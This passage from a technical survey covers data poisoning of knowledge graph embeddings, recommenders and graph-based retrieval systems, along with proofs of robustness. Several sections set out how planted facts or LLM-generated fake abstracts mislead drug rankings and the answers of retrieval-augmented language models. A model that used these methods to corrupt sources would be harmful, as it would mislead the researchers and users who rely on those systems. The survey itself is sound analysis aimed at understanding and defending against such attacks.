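| LLMAtKGE | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

On WN18RR, four different deletion methods lowered MRR to between 0.21 and 0.30. They probably deleted many of the same facts. Betz and colleagues found that the mirror rule explains many of the targets on this graph. Cosine similarity, which always chooses the mirror fact in DistMult if there is one, lowered MRR to about 0.25 both in their tests and in those of Bhardwaj and colleagues. Deleting every target's mirror fact would probably work about as well as using a language model, although none of these papers reports results for this method alone.

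Small differences between the methods mean little, because the same method has given very different results in different studies. In *LLMAtKGE*'s full results, deleting facts chosen by influence function left ConvE's MRR on WN18RR at 0.86, the same as random deletion. Bhardwaj and colleagues had cut it to 0.22 with the same method on the same graph. The sample of targets may also be small. *LLMAtKGE* targets only facts that all four of its models rank first, and in the earlier study, TransE ranked only 15 of the WN18RR test facts first.

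Deletion was much more effective than addition on WN18RR. AnyBURL, the table's best addition attack, lowered MRR only to 0.86. The symmetry attack, which the table leaves out, lowered MRR from 0.90 to 0.57 by adding facts. It made two additions per target and used easier targets, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, adding facts seems to work poorly mainly when the attacker tries to counter the evidence for the true answer, and better when the attacker creates evidence for a false one.

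On FB15k-237, most of the attacks lowered the targets' MRR little more than random changes did. LLMAtKGE's deletions left it at 0.65, compared with 0.66 for random deletions. PLM-Attack lowered it most, to 0.57. It is strange, however, that random changes to a graph of 272,115 facts lowered the targets' MRR by a third.

### Damage that isn't due to the attack

Betz and colleagues found that much of this apparent damage comes from how researchers measure it. Suppose the target is (Einstein, nationality, Switzerland) and the training data contain (Einstein, nationality, Germany). The evaluation normally removes Germany from the ranking because it is another correct answer. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' protocol, deleting the fact about Germany also takes Germany off the list of known answers, so it stays in the ranking. If the model ranks Germany above Switzerland, the target falls from first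 place to second and its reciprocal rank halves, even if the model hasn't changed. The protocol also put most of the other test facts back into the ranking after the attack, which added more competitors.

To measure this effect, Betz and colleagues applied the protocol to a model without retraining it on the altered data. MRR fell from 1.00 to 0.756, compared with 0.619 under the attack, so almost two-thirds of the total drop was not caused by poisoning.

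They then kept the list of known answers fixed and, as a control, retrained the model on the original data. The figures below are DistMult's MRR, averaged over five runs.

| Change to the training data | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| None, retrained only | 0.992 | 0.865 |
| Random deletion near the target | 0.916 | 0.869 |
| Deletion by AnyBURL | 0.244 | 0.822 |

On WN18RR, the attack causes almost all of the damage. On FB15k-237, retraining alone lowered MRR by 0.135, and AnyBURL's deletions lowered it by only 0.043 more. *LLMAtKGE*'s figure of 0.66 for random deletion matches Bhardwaj and colleagues' figure and is far below 0.869, so its comparison probably uses the older protocol. The gap between an attack and random deletion is therefore more informative than the drop from 1.00.

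Retraining lowers the score partly because researchers choose targets that the model already ranks first. These facts can't rise, and some rank first only because of the random numbers used in training and may fall when the model is trained again. This matters more on FB15k-237, where DistMult ranked only 1,183 of 20,438 test facts (6 percent) first, than on WN18RR, where it ranked 38 percent first. *LLMAtKGE*'s stricter choice of targets should reduce this effect, since four models are less likely than one to rank the same fact first by luck.

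### Why redundancy protects a prediction

FB15k-237 is also harder to attack because it contains more evidence for each prediction. An average entity appears in about 38 training facts there, compared with about four in WN18RR. Betz and colleagues give the example of the voice actor Miyuki Sawashiro, whose Japanese nationality AnyBURL inferred from her birth in Tokyo. Deleting her birthplace would probably not change the prediction, because the graph also records that she lives in Tokyo and that she is a Japanese voice actor. When Betz and colleagues ran several deletion attacks in a row on such targets, each time without the facts already deleted, they kept finding new evidence.

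Redundancy may also explain why the most plausible facts aren't the most influential. In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues sorted training facts into ten groups by plausibility score, then corrupted facts from one group at a time to see which reduced a model's overall accuracy most. They tested eight models on five graphs. On the three denser graphs, corruption usually did the most harm in groups with fairly high scores, but not the highest. On the two sparser graphs, including WN18RR, corrupting low-scoring facts often did more damage.

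Memariani and colleagues suggest that the highest-scoring facts are so well supported elsewhere that the model can do without them, and that in a sparse graph even a poorly fitted fact may be one of the few that describe an entity. They didn't measure that support directly, so this is a plausible guess.

### Does a successful deletion explain the prediction?

Many of these methods can also explain a model's predictions. If deleting a fact makes a prediction fail, the model presumably relied on that fact. Before drawing this conclusion, researchers have to check that the prediction survives retraining on the original data, which many predictions on FB15k-237 don't. They also have to rule out interference from deletions made for other targets, because these experiments delete facts for up to 100 targets at once and then retrain a single model. Betz and colleagues argue that interference is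 rare when there are few targets.

A deletion that leaves the prediction unchanged is much weaker evidence. In the small graph, the mirror fact alone might be enough to support the prediction, and so might the two facts about Ilse together. Deleting any one of these facts would then change nothing, and someone who tested one fact at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Testing sets of facts, as Kelpie does, avoids this mistake, but a larger set has an unfair advantage because deleting it removes more evidence. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* criticises studies for comparing explanations by their effect without considering how many facts each one uses.

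Even the right fact may not explain much without the rule that connects it to the prediction. In one of Betz and colleagues' examples, the model predicts that cheese contains carbohydrate, and the supporting fact is that milk does. That fact explains the prediction only when combined with the rule that cheese tends to contain the same nutrients as milk, which AnyBURL learned with a confidence of 0.86.

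AnyBURL learns its rules from the graph without using the model. Its deletions succeeded on WN18RR, which is good evidence that models trained on that dataset rely on mirror facts. The deletions had little effect on FB15k-237, so there is much less reason to think that the rules describe what the models learned there.

CRIAGE's explanations come from the model, so they can reveal its mistakes. Pezeshkpour and colleagues collected the most influential facts for many predictions on YAGO3-10 and looked for patterns. Both DistMult and ConvE often inferred a person's child from the child of that person's spouse, which is usually right. ConvE also wrongly inferred that a place was in one country from the fact that it was in a neighbouring country.

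The language model's written reasons in *LLMAtKGE* are easier to read but less closely tied to the model under attack. They are convincing when the language model recommends deleting a mirror fact. But when adding a fact to attack the link between "feverish" and "pyrexia", it chose the entity "unfitness" because the related adjective is "unfit" rather than "feverish". DistMult and the other models under attack store only a vector for each entity and are not given its spelling or definition, so this reasoning can't describe how the planted fact would affect them.

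## Damage to the systems that rely on the graph

The attacks on knowledge graphs described so far mostly aim to change a model's predictions about chosen facts. Companies and researchers use these graphs for larger tasks, such as answering security questions, finding drugs for a disease and recommending products. An attacker can harm these applications by lowering a model's overall accuracy or by planting facts that lead to a particular answer.

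### Lowering accuracy across a whole graph

An attacker may not know which questions people will ask a model. *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who tries to lower a model's accuracy on all the test facts at once, without knowing those facts or the model.

Like AnyBURL's attack, this attack uses logical rules. A program called NCRL learns rules with two conditions, such as "if X was born in Z and Z is located in Y, X has the nationality Y". For each relation, the attack keeps the 50 rules with the highest confidence. When a rule predicts a fact that is already in the graph, the fact gets the rule's confidence as a score. The attack combines each fact's scores and deletes the facts with the highest combined scores.

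Suppose the graph records that Einstein was born in Ulm, that Ulm is in Germany and that Einstein is German. The attack would delete his nationality, which a model could still infer from the other two facts. But if it deletes thousands of nationalities, the model has fewer examples from which to learn that birthplace predicts nationality.

To choose which facts to add, the attack starts with the ten least reliable rules for each relation and makes them worse by replacing one relation in the conditions. If "studied in" replaced "born in" in the rule above, for example, the rule would predict that every foreign student is a citizen of the country they study in. The attack picks replacement relations that often occur with the same entities, because a rule with a place where a person should be would predict nothing. It then adds facts that the bad rules predict.

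The table shows Hits@10, in percent, after changes to 10 percent of the training facts (about 27,200 facts on FB15k-237 and 8,700 on WN18RR). Unlike the other two models, RNNLogic predicts with learned rules.

| Graph and model | Clean | Random deletion | Rule-based deletion | Random addition | Rule-based addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 48.2 | 45.4 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 42.3 |
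| FB15k-237, DistMult | 40.4 | 38.5 | 37.5 | 40.9 | 38.3 |
| FB15k-237, RNNLogic | 48.5 | 45.3 | 38.1 | 47.9 | 47.5 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 49.9 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 47.1 | 43.2 |
| WN18RR, DistMult | 52.9 | 48.3 | 44.9 | 51.6 | 47.7 |
| WN18RR, RNNLogic | 52.5 | 46.6 | 36.3 | 50.0 | 42.7 |

For TransE and DistMult, random deletion did 58 to 80 percent as much damage as rule-based deletion, so most of the harm came from losing a tenth of the data. Which facts were deleted mattered more for RNNLogic, which depends on the rules that the attack targets. Hits@10 understates the damage from adding facts. On WN18RR, the additions cut DistMult's MRR from 0.39 to 0.24, so many correct entities slipped down the list but stayed in the top ten.

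Memariani and colleagues used smaller attack budgets and no rules. They sorted facts by plausibility score to choose which to change, then replaced one part of each chosen fact with a random entity or relation. Changing 2 percent of FB15k-237, or about 5,400 facts, lowered DistMult's MRR by 5.8 percent, compared with 4.1 percent when the facts were chosen at random. On WN18RR, DualE was the most fragile of the eight models they tested. Changing 6 percent of that dataset lowered its MRR by 44.5 percent, compared with 30.9 percent for random choices.

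These comparisons favour the attack because, for each setting, Memariani and colleagues compare the most damaging of ten score groups with a single random baseline. The worst of ten noisy results will usually look worse than one result, even if the scores are useless for choosing facts. But on the denser graphs, the statistically significant drops are concentrated in the upper score groups, which probably wouldn't happen by chance alone, so the scores do seem to help.

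An attacker has to change thousands of facts to degrade a whole model, but on WN18RR, deleting one well-chosen fact was often enough to displace a single correct answer.

### Models that several organisations train together

Hospitals that want to train a shared model without showing one another their records can use federated training, in which each hospital sends only its entity vectors to a server for merging. *Quantifying and Defending against Privacy Threats on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2023) points out that a malicious participant can alter the vectors it sends.

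The attacker in *Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* wants another participant's model to predict chosen false facts, but can't see or edit that participant's graph. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker infers which of the relations they want to exploit are in the victim's graph.
2. The attacker creates false facts with those relations and trains a separate "shadow" model on them.
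3. The attacker sends the server vectors based on the shadow model, adjusting them from round to round.

The attacker's influence should depend heavily on the number of participants. If the server simply averages the vectors and two honest participants place Einstein at (0.6, 0.8), an attacker who reports (−0.3, 0.8) moves the average to (0.3, 0.8). With 99 honest participants, the same report moves it only to (0.591, 0.8). The example commands in the published code set up three participants. If the experiments also used three, the attack's 100 percent success rate against TransE on WN18RR is little evidence of how well it would work in a large federation.

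### Questions that take several steps

A security analyst might ask how to stop malware that targets BusyBox, a software package for small devices, and floods websites with traffic. Answering this takes several steps through a graph. A reasoning system starts from the vectors for BusyBox and the flooding attack and applies a learned transformation for each relation to reach the likely malware. It then applies the transformation for "mitigated by" and returns the entities closest to the resulting point.

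The ROAR attack, from *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, makes a knowledge graph reasoning system give the attacker's chosen answer to every question that contains a trigger, such as "malware that targets BusyBox". The attacker can plant facts in the graph, add "bait evidence" to the question, or do both. A malware author can add bait evidence by giving a program an extra behaviour, which an analyst then includes in the question. Only the planted facts are data poisoning, because bait evidence doesn't change the training data.

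The table shows how often the chosen answer reached the top five. The researchers picked answers that the clean system ranked low.

| Trigger | Chosen answer | Clean | Best adapted link-prediction attack | Planted facts | Planted facts and bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sore throat (diagnosis) | Cold | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Sore throat (treatment) | Throat lozenges | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
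| Google Chrome (vulnerability) | Bypass a restriction | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Google Chrome (mitigation) | Download new Chrome release | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Doctor of Medicine (edition) | *The Communist Manifesto* | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The adapted attacks move the trigger's entity towards the chosen answer. ROAR instead optimises the vectors over a sample of complete questions, which probably explains why it outperforms them. It is also designed to avoid affecting other questions, and accuracy on those fell by at most 0.05.

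When it used bait, the attack came close to its best results with 50 to 100 planted facts, about 0.01 percent of the 996,000 facts in the security graph. Planting 200 worked less well in some tests, perhaps because the facts interfered with one another.

Most of the chosen answers are sensible, so the medical and security tests don't show that an attacker could get a harmful drug recommended. The *Communist Manifesto* result does suggest the answer need not relate to the question. The attacker also knew half of the medical and general graphs, 70 percent of the security graph and the type of embedding. When the surrogate used a different type of model, planted facts raised the top-five rate by 0.50 instead of 0.76 for treatments, and by 0.14 instead of 0.50 for vulnerabilities.

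### From a planted abstract to a drug ranking

Many medical graphs are built by software that extracts facts from papers, so an attacker can plant a fact by writing a text. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed such an attack, Scorpius, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*. They built a graph of 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes from about 3.8 million abstracts.

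A sentence becomes a fact in four steps:

1. Software tags the names of drugs, diseases and genes.
2. A parser finds the shortest chain of grammatical links between two names.
3. A lookup table translates that chain into a relation.
4. If different sentences give the same pair different relations, the most common one wins.

If no real paper links two names, a single false sentence decides the vote. A KGE model such as DistMult then trains on the graph and ranks the drugs for each disease.

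Scorpius first chooses a link missing from the graph that would raise the drug's rank without looking suspicious. The link does not have to connect the drug directly to the disease. In one example, the drug is pregabalin, the disease is pterygia (a growth on the eye), and Scorpius links pregabalin to the protein elastin. If other facts connect elastin with the disease, the new link can move pregabalin's vector closer to the disease's.

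To plant this link, Scorpius takes a real sentence about mice that received "a selective COX-1 inhibitor (SC-560)" and replaces the two names with elastin and pregabalin. ChatGPT expands the sentence into an abstract. BioBART, a biomedical language model, rewrites the surrounding text but keeps the words that the extraction software needs. The resulting abstract describes a study of clogged arteries in mice, so someone checking the literature on pterygia would have no reason to read it.

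The main test paired each of the 80 most mentioned drugs with five random diseases. Yang and colleagues report that one abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 to the top ten in 71.3 percent of cases. Rare and new drugs were even easier to promote, as one would expect, since the graph has few real facts about them.

Even crude texts can make the extraction step produce false links. Yang and colleagues took real abstracts and swapped in the names of a drug and a disease that had no link in the graph. With each of four extraction programs, at least 30 percent of the pairs became linked. When they also replaced 60 percent of the words at random, at least 20 percent of the pairs still became linked.

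Yang and colleagues added the false abstracts to the collection themselves, so they didn't test whether a journal or preprint server would accept them. A graph built from preprints was easier to poison than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers. The drug also rose less in the ranking when a strict filter removed suspicious links. A high rank in such a graph is only a reason to investigate a drug, so the most direct harm would be to researchers who spend time and money testing a useless one.

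### Product graphs and recommenders

Some recommenders also use a graph of facts about products, such as their brands and categories. They can add a product's vector from a KGE model to the vector they learn from purchases. In the running example, the crime novel at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.35 for a camper at (0.8, 0.3). If false facts that put the novel in the camping category shift its graph vector by (0.5, 0), its score rises to 0.75 without any fake users.

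Real purchases could counteract this shift as the recommender trains, so this kind of attack should work best for new products that few people have bought. It would have no effect on a model like SASRec, which doesn't use a graph.

Zhao and colleagues suggest, only as an illustration, that adding a wrong category to an item could lead a recommender to show it to people with no interest in it. None of the graph-poisoning studies described in this report measured how altered facts change next-item recommendations. Researchers could measure this by training the same recommender once with a clean product graph and once with a poisoned one, then comparing the target item's hit ratio.

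Graphs can also help an attacker who uses fake users. *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2022) introduced KGAttack, which uses a knowledge graph to choose the items for fake profiles. Like LOKI, it learns which items to choose by reinforcement learning. It leaves the graph unchanged and poisons the record of users' choices. For example, if the graph links the crime novel to a camping guide through a shared subject, a fake user could choose both. Facts about products are often public, so they are easier to get than the private histories that LOKI uses to group items.

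### Graphs that language models read

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up information relevant to a question and puts it into a language model's prompt. *RAG Safety* tests systems that retrieve facts from a knowledge graph. The attacker can read the graph and add facts to it, but can't see the retrieval software, the language model or the system's answers.

For each question, GPT-4 generates five wrong but plausible answers. A second language model, trained on the graph, generates chains of relations that could lead to an answer. The attacker follows each chain to its last step and attaches a wrong answer there. One test question asks, in effect, which languages people speak in the country that appointed Michelle Bachelet to office. The attack added the claim that Chileans speak Italian, among other false claims, and the system's answer changed from Spanish alone to Italian,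 German, French and Spanish.

The attacker could add at most 20 facts per question, about 0.5 percent of the roughly 4,200 available for each. The table gives results, in percent, for four systems on WebQSP, a set of 1,628 questions about Freebase.

| System | Exactly right, clean | Exactly right, random additions | Exactly right, attack | At least one right answer, clean | At least one right answer, attack |
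|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 45.8 | 40.9 | 8.9 | 85.9 | 75.6 |
| GCR | 44.3 | 44.0 | 34.5 | 89.8 | 85.8 |
| SubgraphRAG | 51.3 | 49.7 | 27.5 | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| G-retriever | 31.9 | 31.6 | 25.9 | 72.4 | 67.4 |

The attack mostly added wrong answers without removing the right ones. Even RoG, which did worst, gave at least one right answer to three-quarters of the questions. But a user who sees Italian listed before Spanish would still be misled.

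RoG and SubgraphRAG, the two systems that the researchers examined in detail, retrieved planted facts for over 90 percent of the questions, but their language models did not use all of these facts. On a harder set of questions, SubgraphRAG repeated a planted answer in only about half of the cases where it had retrieved one. GCR may have held up better than RoG because it leaves the final choice to a general-purpose language model, which can reject answers that conflict with what it learned in training.

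*RAG Safety* calls this data poisoning, but unlike the attacks on embeddings, it leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. The attack succeeds if the system retrieves the planted fact and the language model bases its answer on it, so the fact doesn't have to outweigh real facts during training. If the system reads the live graph, the attack starts working as soon as the fact appears and stops when someone removes it. A poisoned KGE model keeps its distorted vectors until someone retrains it on corrected data.

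Some systems, known as GraphRAG, build the graph from documents, so an attacker can poison them through text, as with Scorpius. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports that changing 48 of 94,496 words let an attacker control specific answers with a 93.1 percent success rate. A second attack altered pronouns and other references so that the software confused one entity with another. Changing 60 of 134,072 words this way cut accuracy from 95 to 50 percent. These collections are about the length of a novel. An attacker would presumably need to change more words in a larger collection that repeats its main facts.

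*KEPo* (2026) describes an attack that adds text presenting a false claim as a later development of the true one. The graph then connects the false claim to genuine facts on the same subject, and the language model tends to use the false claim over those facts when they conflict. Very short texts worked poorly because they could not fit both the original fact and the false update.

### How long a planted fact lasts

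In most of these experiments, the researchers altered a fixed copy of a graph or text collection and used it immediately. On a public graph such as Wikidata, other editors may remove a false fact before anyone trains on it.

Wikidata editors already deal with vandalism. In *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases* (2015), Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues identified more than 100,000 cases among 24 million manual edits, about 0.4 percent. About 58 percent were in text, such as names and descriptions, which leaves about 42,000 in structured content such as triples. They looked for edits that other editors had reversed, so the count misses vandalism that nobody noticed, and a plausible false fact is more likely to escape notice than an insult in a description.

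By comparison, the rule-based attack by Zhao and colleagues changed about 27,200 facts in FB15k-237, a small extract from Freebase. The same number of changes to Wikidata would equal more than half the cases of structured vandalism that Heindorf and colleagues found in its history up to the time of their study. The targeted attacks need far fewer edits and are more likely to go unnoticed.

How many false facts an attacker must add depends on how many survive until someone copies the graph for training. Suppose a company copies it every 30 days and editors remove each false fact after three days. A fact added on a random day has a one in ten chance of being in the copy. The direct attack on FB15k needs eight added facts per target, so it would take about 80 edits per target. An attacker who knows the copying date could add eight facts the day before. Either way, an editor who finds one false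 fact may check the account's other edits and remove them all.

None of the studies in this section measured how long its planted facts would survive on a public graph, which would have required vandalising one. Survival times probably differ between fields. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* notes that security graphs have to take in new threat reports quickly, often from open sources, which leaves little time to check them. Medical graphs rely more on curated sources but need more third-party data as they grow.

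## What has been proved about how far poisoning can move a model

Experiments can understate how far poisoning can move a model, because a better attack might achieve more than the one tested. A proof can cover every attack within a given budget. The oldest proofs concern collaborative filtering, a family of methods that predict what a user will like from other users' choices.

### Fake users in the neighbourhood

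A nearest-neighbour recommender finds the users whose past ratings most resemble a customer's and predicts the customer's opinion from theirs. *Collaborative Recommendation: A Robustness Analysis* (O'Mahony, Hurley and colleagues, 2004) derives a limit on such a recommender's prediction error for a product that manipulators target. The limit depends on the manipulators' share of the ratings. According to *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009), the analysis assumes that there are a great many users, that each has rated every product, that the manipulators rate as honest users would except on the targeted product, and that the recommender predicts the majority opinion among the neighbours.

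Suppose that 30 percent of a customer's honest neighbours like the crime novel from the earlier examples, and the recommender uses five neighbours. Without manipulation, a majority of the five likes the novel 16 percent of the time. If 10 percent of potential neighbours are fake users who all like it, that figure rises to 27 percent. In a very large neighbourhood, fake users must make up 2/7 of the neighbours, or about 29 percent, to produce a majority for the novel.

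### Why a long history can help

Yan and Van Roy proved a more general result for what they call linear algorithms. Such an algorithm learns how likely each complete set of ratings is. If a share r of the data comes from manipulators, it learns a weighted average:

P = (1 − r) × P_honest + r × P_fake.

The bound follows in a few steps. P is never less than (1 − r) × P_honest, so the logarithm of P_honest / P is at most ln(1/(1 − r)). Averaged over honest users' ratings, this logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergence for n ratings is the sum of the divergences for the individual predictions, so

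average distortion per prediction ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r)).

When ratings run from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change in the predicted rating is at most the square root of half this bound. If 10 percent of the data is manipulated and a customer has rated 22 products, the change is at most 0.049. A system that predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80 percent of the time would still be right at least 75 percent of the time, on average. If 50 percent of the data is manipulated, the customer needs to have rated 139 products for the same 75 percent guarantee.

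The bound holds even if the manipulators work together and know all the honest data. The more products a real customer rates, the clearer it becomes that the ratings fit P_honest better than P_fake, so the fake data get less weight.

Nearest-neighbour algorithms don't always correct themselves in this way. In Yan and Van Roy's counterexample, fake users copy honest users' ratings and fill in the blanks with wrong ones. No matter how many products the customer rates, a third of the neighbours used for every second prediction are wrong. The root-mean-square distortion stays at 0.24, while a linear algorithm is guaranteed to have lower distortion from the seventh rating on.

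Yan and Van Roy also tested three algorithms on Netflix ratings from 4,000 users, adding enough fake users to make up 10, 30 or 50 percent of the total. Distortion stayed below the bound with a linear algorithm and with naive Bayes, which behaves like a linear algorithm when there is enough data, but was far above it with nearest neighbours.

The bound gives weak protection against someone promoting a single product, because it limits only the average distortion over all the products a customer rates. It allows a total squared distortion of up to ½ ln(1/(1 − r)) for a history of any length. With 1 percent manipulated data, one product's predicted rating could move by 0.07 within the bound if all the others stayed the same. That could lift an obscure product past many competitors. Yan and Van Roy state that they offer no guarantee for individual products.

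### The price of distrusting newcomers

A recommender can also limit each account's influence until the account has proved useful. Resnick and Sami introduced one such algorithm, the Influence Limiter, in 2007 and summarise it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*.

For each customer, the algorithm tracks how much every other rater has improved or worsened its predictions for that customer. Suppose the system estimates a 0.6 chance that a customer will like a tent, and a new rating from someone else raises this to 0.7. If the customer then likes the tent, the squared error has fallen from 0.16 to 0.09, and the rater gains a credit of 0.07. If the customer dislikes it, the error has risen from 0.36 to 0.49, and the rater loses 0.13.

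The Influence Limiter scales down each rating so that the rater can never lose more than their accumulated credit plus a small allowance, c/F. Here F is the number of fake accounts the system must withstand, and c is the most damage they may do together. Each account can do at most c/F in net damage, so F accounts can do at most c, however many honest raters there are. An attacker could build up credit by rating honestly and then use it to promote a bad product, but except for the allowance, the earlier ratings would have helped the customer at least as much as the last one hurt.

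An honest newcomer starts with the same allowance. If c is 1 and F is 1,000, the allowance is 0.001, and the system discards most of the information in the newcomer's first ratings. If each useful rating doubles the allowance, it takes ten useful ratings to reach about 1, or 20 if the system must withstand a million fake accounts. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost per honest rater grows no faster than the logarithm of F/c.

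No algorithm with the same guarantee can do fundamentally better in the worst case. The proof uses attackers who rate at random. Some of them look well informed for a while by luck, so a system needs many ratings to tell them from informed raters and must limit the influence of both in the meantime. A system that had to withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would have to discard everything honest raters contribute. A cost or limit on registering accounts therefore provides protection that no recommendation algorithm can provide alone.

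The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating on a prediction. Resnick and Sami note that an attacker could also use a rating to distort the predictions that follow later ratings, and they leave protection against this to future work. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* addresses the related problem of whom to trust in an online community. Its protocol limits the damage from each malicious user, and the worst-case loss per user does not depend on the number of users.

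### Voting among many recommenders

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee for the recommendation list itself. PORE trains many recommenders, each on a random subset of s users. In the default version, each recommender votes for one item for every user in its subset, and a user's list is the ten items with the most votes. A fake user can affect only the recommenders whose subsets include it.

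Suppose a shop has five customers, including Anna, and trains a separate recommender on every possible pair of customers. Four pairs include Anna. Three of their recommenders vote to show her the gas canister, and one votes for the headlamp. A fake user adds one more pair that includes Anna, and at worst its recommender also votes for the headlamp. The canister still wins by three votes to two, whatever the fake user bought. Two fake users could force a tie by adding two such pairs, so the guarantee covers only one fake user.

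Larger groups give each recommender more data to learn from, but they also let each fake user influence more votes. If the shop trains on groups of three, Anna is in six clean groups, but one fake user adds four poisoned groups and two fake users add nine.

For longer lists, the theorem takes into account that an item drops out of the top ten only if ten others overtake it. The attacker must therefore divide the poisoned votes among ten items. Let q be the share of the clean votes that go to a user's strongest genuine item, Q the combined share of its ten strongest rivals, and ρ the number of poisoned subsets for each clean one, counting only subsets that include the user. The item is certain to stay on the list if

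q > (Q + ρ)/10.

With n real users and e fake ones, ρ + 1 is the product of (n − 1 + j)/(n − s + j) for j from 1 to e, which grows roughly exponentially with e.

Jia and colleagues measure certified precision, the share of a user's list that is guaranteed to consist of films the user rated in the held-out data. It falls as the number of fake users grows, and the formula shows where it must reach zero. MovieLens-100K has 943 users, and the default subset size is 200. Ten fake users create 9.6 poisoned subsets for every clean one, and eleven create more than 12. Even if every clean recommender voted for the same film, the guarantee would hold for at most ten fake users. On MovieLens-1M, with 6,040 users and subsets of 500, the limit would be 27 fake users. This is 0.45 percent of the number of real users, less than half of the 1 percent that attack studies usually allow. In practice the votes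 are more scattered, so the guarantees end sooner.

PORE has little effect on accuracy when there is no attack. With a recommender based on item similarity, the share of the top ten recommendations that users had rated was 33.3 percent with PORE and 33.1 percent without it on MovieLens-100K, and 26.3 and 27.0 percent on MovieLens-1M. But this comparison used larger subsets, of 300 and 1,000 users, for which the guarantees would end at 6 and 13 fake users. PORE needs a lot of computation, because it trains 100,000 recommenders by default.

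Jia and colleagues designed PORE to defend against attacks that make recommendations worse in general, and they leave promotion attacks to future work. If the guarantee covers nine of the ten places, the attacker's product can still take the tenth. Keeping it out requires a guarantee for all ten, which the default settings can't provide on MovieLens-100K. This is because the item with the fewest votes among the ten has at most a tenth of the clean votes, while a single fake user adds poisoned votes equal to 27 percent of the clean total.

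### Does spreading out the vectors help an attacker?

*Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*, which introduced the CLeaR attack, gives a theoretical explanation of why recommenders trained with contrastive learning may be easier to poison. Ordinary training pulls users and popular items into clusters and leaves unpopular items far away. Contrastive training matches altered versions of the same user or item and pushes different ones apart. Pushing them apart spreads the vectors more evenly, so an unpopular item starts closer to more users and an attack doesn't have to move it as far.

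The paper connects this spreading to singular values, which measure how far a set of vectors extends in each of its main directions. For N vectors, with singular values σ′ and σ″ in the two altered versions, it proves that

contrastive loss < N × (largest σ′σ″) − (sum of all σ′σ″) + N ln N.

The bound is lower when no single direction dominates. A small example uses four vectors of length 1 in a plane, with the two versions identical. If all four vectors point north, the bound is 17.5 and the actual loss is 5.5. If they point north, south, east and west, the bound is 9.5 and the loss is 2.5.

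But equal singular values don't guarantee an even spread. If two vectors point north and two point east, the singular values are equal and the bound is again 9.5, although the vectors form two tight clusters and the loss is 4.0. The paper wrongly treats minimising the bound as equivalent to minimising the loss. The theorem also doesn't involve target items or fake users, so only experiments support the link to easier promotion.

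Those experiments support part of the argument. The researchers poisoned four datasets with fake users who chose random items, then compared four contrastive recommenders with LightGCN, the non-contrastive model on which all four are built. The targets' HR@50 was higher for the contrastive recommender in all 16 comparisons. On DouBan, it ranged from 0.0019 to 0.0059 for the contrastive recommenders, compared with 0.0010 for LightGCN.

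CLeaR tries to spread the vectors further while also raising the target's rank. On the Epinions dataset, with a contrastive model called SGL, aiming only for a higher rank gave an HR@50 of 0.0219, and adding the spreading objective raised it to 0.0415. The added objective helped in all eight combinations of model and dataset tested. But by itself, it did worse than random fake users in three of the eight. Spreading seems to help an attack that already pushes the target towards users, but there is little evidence that it promotes an item on its own.

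### Models that use the order of purchases

PORE comes closest to covering a sequential recommender such as SASRec. Its proof works for any training method and treats each user's data as a unit, so it should also apply to time-ordered histories. Jia and colleagues tested it only with recommenders that ignore order, and using it with SASRec would require training thousands of models, which would take a lot of computation. The guarantee covers only attacks that add users, not changes to real customers' histories or to product titles.

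Yan and Van Roy's bound holds for any order in which a customer rates products, but their model assumes that the order doesn't affect the customer's opinions. The same derivation would work for a sequential model if adding data simply averaged the probabilities it assigns to whole purchase histories, but neural networks such as SASRec don't learn this way. The Influence Limiter requires calculating how each new rating changes a prediction, which is hard for a neural network that learns from millions of actions together.

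The recommenders in the CLeaR experiments all ignore the order of a user's interactions. Zhao and colleagues tested sequential models and found that CL4SRec, which uses contrastive learning, was not consistently easier to poison than SASRec.

### No sound certificate for knowledge graphs

A useful certificate for a KGE model would guarantee that a prediction stays the same when a given number of training facts are added or deleted. There seems to be no valid published certificate of this kind.

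Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, claims to provide one. The method trains 100 models on random parts of the graph, keeping each fact with probability p, and lets the models vote. If a share v of the models supports the winning entity, the thesis claims that the prediction survives any change to at most

ln(v/(1 − v)) / (2 × |ln(1 − p)|)

facts, rounded down. With v = 0.92 and p = 0.7, this gives one fact.

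A simple count contradicts the claim. A planted fact would appear in about 70 percent of the training sets. The theorem is supposed to hold for any model and any attack, including a model that gives the attacker's answer whenever that fact is present. With such a model, the correct answer would get only 92 percent of the remaining 30 percent of votes, about 28 percent in total, and would lose.

A valid guarantee of this type would require much smaller training sets. Even if all the clean models agreed and each had one vote, p would have to be below 50 percent for the guarantee to hold against one added fact. For the eight additions per target that Zhang and colleagues allowed on FB15k, p would have to be below 8.3 percent, and models trained on so little of the graph would probably predict badly. Guo's voting method may still be useful in practice. In experiments, it reduced the success rate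 of the MaSS attack against TransE from 92.3 to 8.7 percent.

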